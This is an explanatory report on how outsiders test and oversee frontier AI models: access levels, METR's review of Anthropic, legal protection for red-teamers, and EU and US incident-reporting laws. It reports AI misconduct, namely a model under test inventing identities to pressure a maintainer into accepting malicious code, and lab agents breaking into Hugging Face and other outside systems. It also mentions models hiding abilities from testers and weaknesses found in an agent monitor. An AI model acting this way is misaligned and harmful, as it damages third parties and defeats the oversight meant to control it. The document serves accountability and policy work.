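Outside testers cannot rule out some rare failures, however much they spend, because only the provider has records of what people really type. Ruling out a one-in-a-million failure takes about three million trials, as in a staged release. That many short requests to Luna would cost only about $390, but they would have to resemble real use, including requests from people in a mental health crisis and people planning crimes.

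A tester with a public account also sees the product only with its safeguards on. If Fable refuses to write an exploit, the tester learns that a classifier worked, but not what the model could do if someone got past it. When the system passes a request to a weaker model, a careless tester may attribute that model's answer to Fable. Without the weights, outside testers cannot inspect the network for hidden behaviour.

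Outside testers also have difficulty tracking changes to a model. API customers can often request a dated version that stays the same, but the company can change the model, instructions or router behind the chat page on any day. If the test scores suddenly fall, an outsider can't tell which part changed. OpenAI did not announce beforehand the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, so users had to infer the change from its answers.

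One advantage of ordinary accounts over official access is that the company doesn't know who is testing. A provider that recognises an evaluator's account could treat it more carefully than others. Identity checks therefore weaken oversight as well as privacy. For example, nobody can secretly test Mythos 5.2, because everyone who uses it has given Anthropic their name.

### How deep an evaluator's access can go

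Evaluators who want more access than a public account gives have to negotiate with the developer. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, set out three levels of access and the security risks of each. They wrote the report for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, after three workshops and other consultations with a total of 39 experts. The first three rows of the table follow their levels, and the last row describes access that needn't include the model at all.

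| Access | What the evaluator gets | A question it can answer | A main security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to queries and basic documentation | Does the product do dangerous things when asked? | The evaluator's working jailbreaks leak |
| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as the probability of each output token; permission to fine-tune; fuller documentation | What could the model do if someone worked hard to draw it out? | Somebody trains the safeguards away |
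| White-box | Weights, training data and design documents | Why does the model behave as it does? | Somebody steals the model |
| Company records and staff | Internal test results, computing records, interviews | Are the company's own claims correct? | Rivals learn how to catch up |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models commits its signatories to give outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". It doesn't define "sufficient", and Hurel and colleagues did not try to. A black-box test might be enough to find out whether a chatbot gives children dangerous advice, but it would be a poor way to find out whether a model is hiding an ability, because the model would hide it from the tester too.

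The report rates each type of access as a high, medium or low contributor to eight risks, leaving out combinations that don't apply. Ordinary queries are a high contributor only to jailbreaks, but a medium contributor to theft, because someone could use the model's answers to copy it. Reading the weights is a high contributor to theft and accidental exposure. The ability to change the weights gets four high ratings, the most of any type. If an evaluator had this ability, an attacker who stole their password could plant a hidden instruction that affects every later user.

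These ratings are the judgement of the experts consulted, and few of the cases behind them involved evaluators. The most relevant case is Meta's LLaMA, which the company gave to approved researchers in February 2023 and which soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Google, which supported the project, also has its own secrets to protect. Even so, the proposed precautions are mostly sensible and cheap. They include passwords that expire when the work ends, hardware security keys, and a log of every session. A more expensive option is to let evaluators work with the weights only inside a locked computing environment from which they can't copy anything.

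The report focuses more on people who abuse access or make mistakes than on models that misbehave during a test. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) links to its account of one such case, which occurred while the UK AI Security Institute was testing Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, the model invented identities and used them to press a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. The institute said it had found no evidence of real-world harm. An evaluator therefore needs to contain the model as well as protect it.

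### METR's review of Anthropic

The most detailed recent example of access to company records is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Public tests can't measure this, since a company may use its strongest models internally for months before anyone outside can use them.

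The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. METR lists training measurements, the computing power used for training in each subject, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model among the information it received (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

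The main measurement uses an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models had risen on the index since October 2025 with how fast they rose from March 2024 to October 2025:

acceleration = points gained per month since October 2025 / points gained per month before

| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
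| Other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked slower than it was, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Not everyone on the METR team agreed with the overall judgement, which also rests on evidence the public can't see.

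METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times, which can be consistent with a doubling. If half of a project is work that becomes 12 times faster and the other half is waiting for training runs, the whole project takes 54% of its former time, making it only 1.8 times as fast.

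Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR said that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material includes key intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Bot Mutiny reports that halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

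METR disclosed two threats to its independence. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR could also lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions. Readers have to take more on trust from METR than from a study whose data they could check, though the criticisms it published are a reason to give it some of that trust.

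The review also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, Anthropic's public risk report described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public wording was technically defensible, but it made the threshold seem further away than the company's own numbers suggested.

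Five days after the review came out, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, so METR's work may not have prompted the statement. METR (2026) had been more critical in May, when it found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey.

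A British parliamentary committee then asked for the unredacted report. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on Anthropic's behalf on 4 December. White said that the missing information could accelerate other developers and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day under the same title. Byrne asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and argued that a reason not to publish something is not a reason to keep it from a committee. Byrne is right, although every extra copy makes a leak more likely. If Anthropic doesn't trust Parliament with the report, it could let the UK AI Security Institute check METR's reasoning and tell the committee what it found.

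Anthropic had already widened this kind of access while METR's review was under way. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace, but that Anthropic can still require redactions. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said that evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests. The redactions make tests almost impossible to repeat, so a second evaluator with the same access would be a better check on METR than any number of outside readers.

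### Legal protection for testers

METR works under an agreement with the company, but most testers have no such agreement. OpenAI's terms forbid users from bypassing its safety measures, and Anthropic's usage policy prohibits jailbreaking without prior authorisation. Someone who tests whether a safeguard works may therefore be breaking the rules, and could lose their account or, in principle, face a lawsuit.

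In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith, and stop suspending their accounts for doing so. In return, testers would follow rules such as reporting serious flaws privately before publishing them. An independent body such as a university could decide who qualifies, to keep companies from choosing only friendly researchers.

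A promise not to ban researchers' accounts probably matters more in practice than a promise not to sue them, because companies ban accounts every day but rarely sue researchers. It is also harder to keep, because a classifier can't distinguish a researcher trying a thousand jailbreaks from a criminal doing the same. The provider therefore has to know about the researcher in advance or offer a quick appeal. If the provider knows in advance, the researcher loses the advantage of testing in secret, whereas an appeal preserves it until the system first flags the account.

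In 2024, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta already promised some legal protection to people who looked for ordinary security flaws, such as a way to read other users' data. OpenAI extended its promise to research on model vulnerabilities and academic safety research after seeing an early draft of the proposal. Anthropic and Meta kept the sole right to decide who had acted in good faith, which made their promises much less reassuring. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other organisations, published a standard promise for AI research that any company can adopt, though it protects testers only from companies that have done so.

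A company's promise cannot prevent a prosecutor from bringing charges. Since 2022, the US Justice Department's policy has been not to charge people for good-faith security research, but it is unclear whether this covers getting a chatbot to produce racist text or instructions for a poison. Hurel and colleagues mention safe-harbour clauses only as one possible term in an evaluator's contract, which would not protect a student with a $20 subscription.

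One objection to protecting testers is that criminals would claim to be researchers. The conditions can deal with most of this, because a tester who attacked a real victim, sold a jailbreak or kept other people's data would lose the protection, and the company could still investigate anyone. The remaining danger is that a tester publishes a method before the company has blocked it, which a fixed waiting period would reduce. The benefit of protecting testers seems much larger than the risk, since so much of what the public knows about these models comes from unpaid testers.

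### What the law requires after release

Some governments now require developers to monitor models after release and report what goes wrong. The table compares the main laws on frontier models.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
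| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Power to take a model off the market | Yes | No | No |

The EU law puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must test each model, assess and reduce large-scale risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. The Commission can demand documents. If they are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, using an API or the source code. If the evaluation reveals a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it, or it can restrict the model's sale or recall the model.

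*EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) gives the limit on fines as €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million.

California's SB 53 relies mainly on publicity. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. Its largest fine is a hundredth of the value of the free usage that Anthropic set aside for Project Glasswing, so embarrassment will probably deter developers more than the fine. New York amended its RAISE Act to follow SB 53 closely, but with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Congress may still override parts of both laws.

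The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. SB 53 covers a model that escapes its developer's control only if somebody dies or is injured. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so California's duty to report it would depend on the deception clause, and OpenAI would be the first to judge whether that clause applied. A rule requiring reports of any unauthorised access to an outside computer would be much easier to apply.

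Britain has no comparable law for frontier models. After the break-in, a parliamentary committee chair asked the government what reporting rules covered such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

ChatGPT has further duties in the EU because it has so many users there. Under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, the European Commission can designate a search engine as "very large" if it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*, reports that ChatGPT's search function had about 159.1 million. The Commission announced ChatGPT's designation on 31 August in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI had until the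 end of November to comply, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*.

OpenAI must now assess and reduce the risks its service poses to society, pay for independent audits, report regularly and give researchers access to data. This last duty could give outside researchers internal data, which testers with public accounts lack most. Approved researchers can request it if they need it to study these risks, and the company can't simply refuse. A team might, for instance, ask how often ChatGPT's answers about an election cited false sources, and in which languages.

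Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the duties apply to ChatGPT's search function. They expect many of the open questions to be answered only as the Commission begins supervising it. A lonely teenager can talk to ChatGPT for hours without the model searching the web, so if the Commission reads the designation narrowly, the audits could miss the conversations that have most worried parents and courts. The law is also based on the number of users in Europe, so it has no effect on a dangerous model with a few hundred customers.

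### Incidents before release

The EU's first cases under the AI Act are likely to concern models that were being tested. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

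On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Whether the Act applies to the incidents is disputed. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, and lawyers told reporters that it therefore covers neither incident. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that stem from a model's development, which would mean little if development were entirely exempt. People familiar with the Commission's plans suggested that the break-ins could count as failures of risk assessment. This seems the better reading for a model that was already on sale when the company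 tested it, but the exemption is a serious obstacle to applying the Act to a model that nobody outside the company could yet use.

The break-ins show a weakness in any rule that takes effect at release. Hugging Face could be harmed whether or not it was OpenAI's customer. A model under test can have internet access, powerful tools and fewer safeguards than the public version, and staff may use it for months before launch. Release still suits rules about public misuse, because the public can't use the model before then. Rules about a model that escapes its developer's control need an earlier trigger, such as the day the model first gets access to outside networks or the day most employees can use it. Brinsa considers the date of employee access one of the most useful in METR's assessment, because it puts unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

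SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But if progress is now twice as fast, as much changes in three months as used to change in six. The developers also write the summaries themselves. A more direct check is to let outsiders attack the controls on internal models. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, did this for three weeks at OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitors its agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the live system, but METR has not verified the fixes, according to Bot Mutiny.

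### What regular oversight would measure

Reviews like METR's examine a company at one point in time. Overseers of a service with more than a billion users also need regular measurements, much as a water company has to test its water every day. Five measurements would cover most of what they need to know.

| Measurement | What it would show | What companies publish now |
|---|---|---|
| Users by plan and model | How many people a fault could reach | OpenAI gives total weekly users, but no regular count for each model |
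| Model changes | Whether new behaviour has an identifiable cause | Release notes for major changes; less about small ones |
| Safeguard errors | How often safeguards block honest people or miss misuse | Anthropic gave an upper limit for affected sessions and later percentage reductions |
| Incidents | What goes wrong, and how often | Cases that the companies select |
| Response times | How long people stay exposed to a known problem | Dates in accounts of single incidents |

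User numbers and response times should be considered together, because a fault's reach depends on both. If 100 million people a day use a faulty model for four days, the exposure is 400 million user-days. Fixing the fault in one day would reduce this as much as cutting the number of users by three quarters. Response time should be measured from the first credible warning, because counting from when the company accepts that there is a problem leaves out any earlier delay and can make the response look faster than it was.

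Trained reviewers could easily estimate the share of sessions flagged by a safeguard that were harmless by checking a random sample of a few hundred. Missed misuse is much harder to find. In the earlier example, a classifier missed 5 harmful sessions among the 950,000 it did not flag. A random sample of 10,000 of those unflagged sessions would have only about a 5% chance of including even one of the five.

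An overseer can get around this by having testers send requests that the safeguards should block. If the safeguards stop all of 300 such requests, the true failure rate for similar requests is probably below 1%. The testers should use ordinary accounts so the company can't prepare for them. They would also need the legal protection described above. They should write new requests each time, because a company can train its classifiers on old ones.

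Incident counts mean little without a common definition of an incident and some record of how hard the company looked for them. Punishing companies for every incident they report would discourage them from looking. Aviation regulators have handled the same problem by protecting people who report near misses and being much stricter with those who hide them. The AI Office could do the same, reserving its largest fines for companies that conceal incidents.

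Most of these figures could be public. The number of people using a model, the date of a change and the time taken to fix a fault would be of little use to attackers or rivals trying to copy the model. The exact requests that get past a classifier would help attackers, so only the regulator and the evaluators should receive them. Monthly reports to the regulator and quarterly reports to the public would probably be enough, with immediate notice of serious incidents.

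OpenAI and Anthropic already collect much of this information to run their services. OpenAI has published estimates of how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, which are more sensitive than most of the information listed in the table. But OpenAI chose the subject, the method and the date, and nobody outside the company could check the result. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand much of the same information from every developer that sells such models in Europe, including Chinese developers, which no American state is likely to be able to compel. It could use its requests for information to ask all of them for the same figures, defined the same way.
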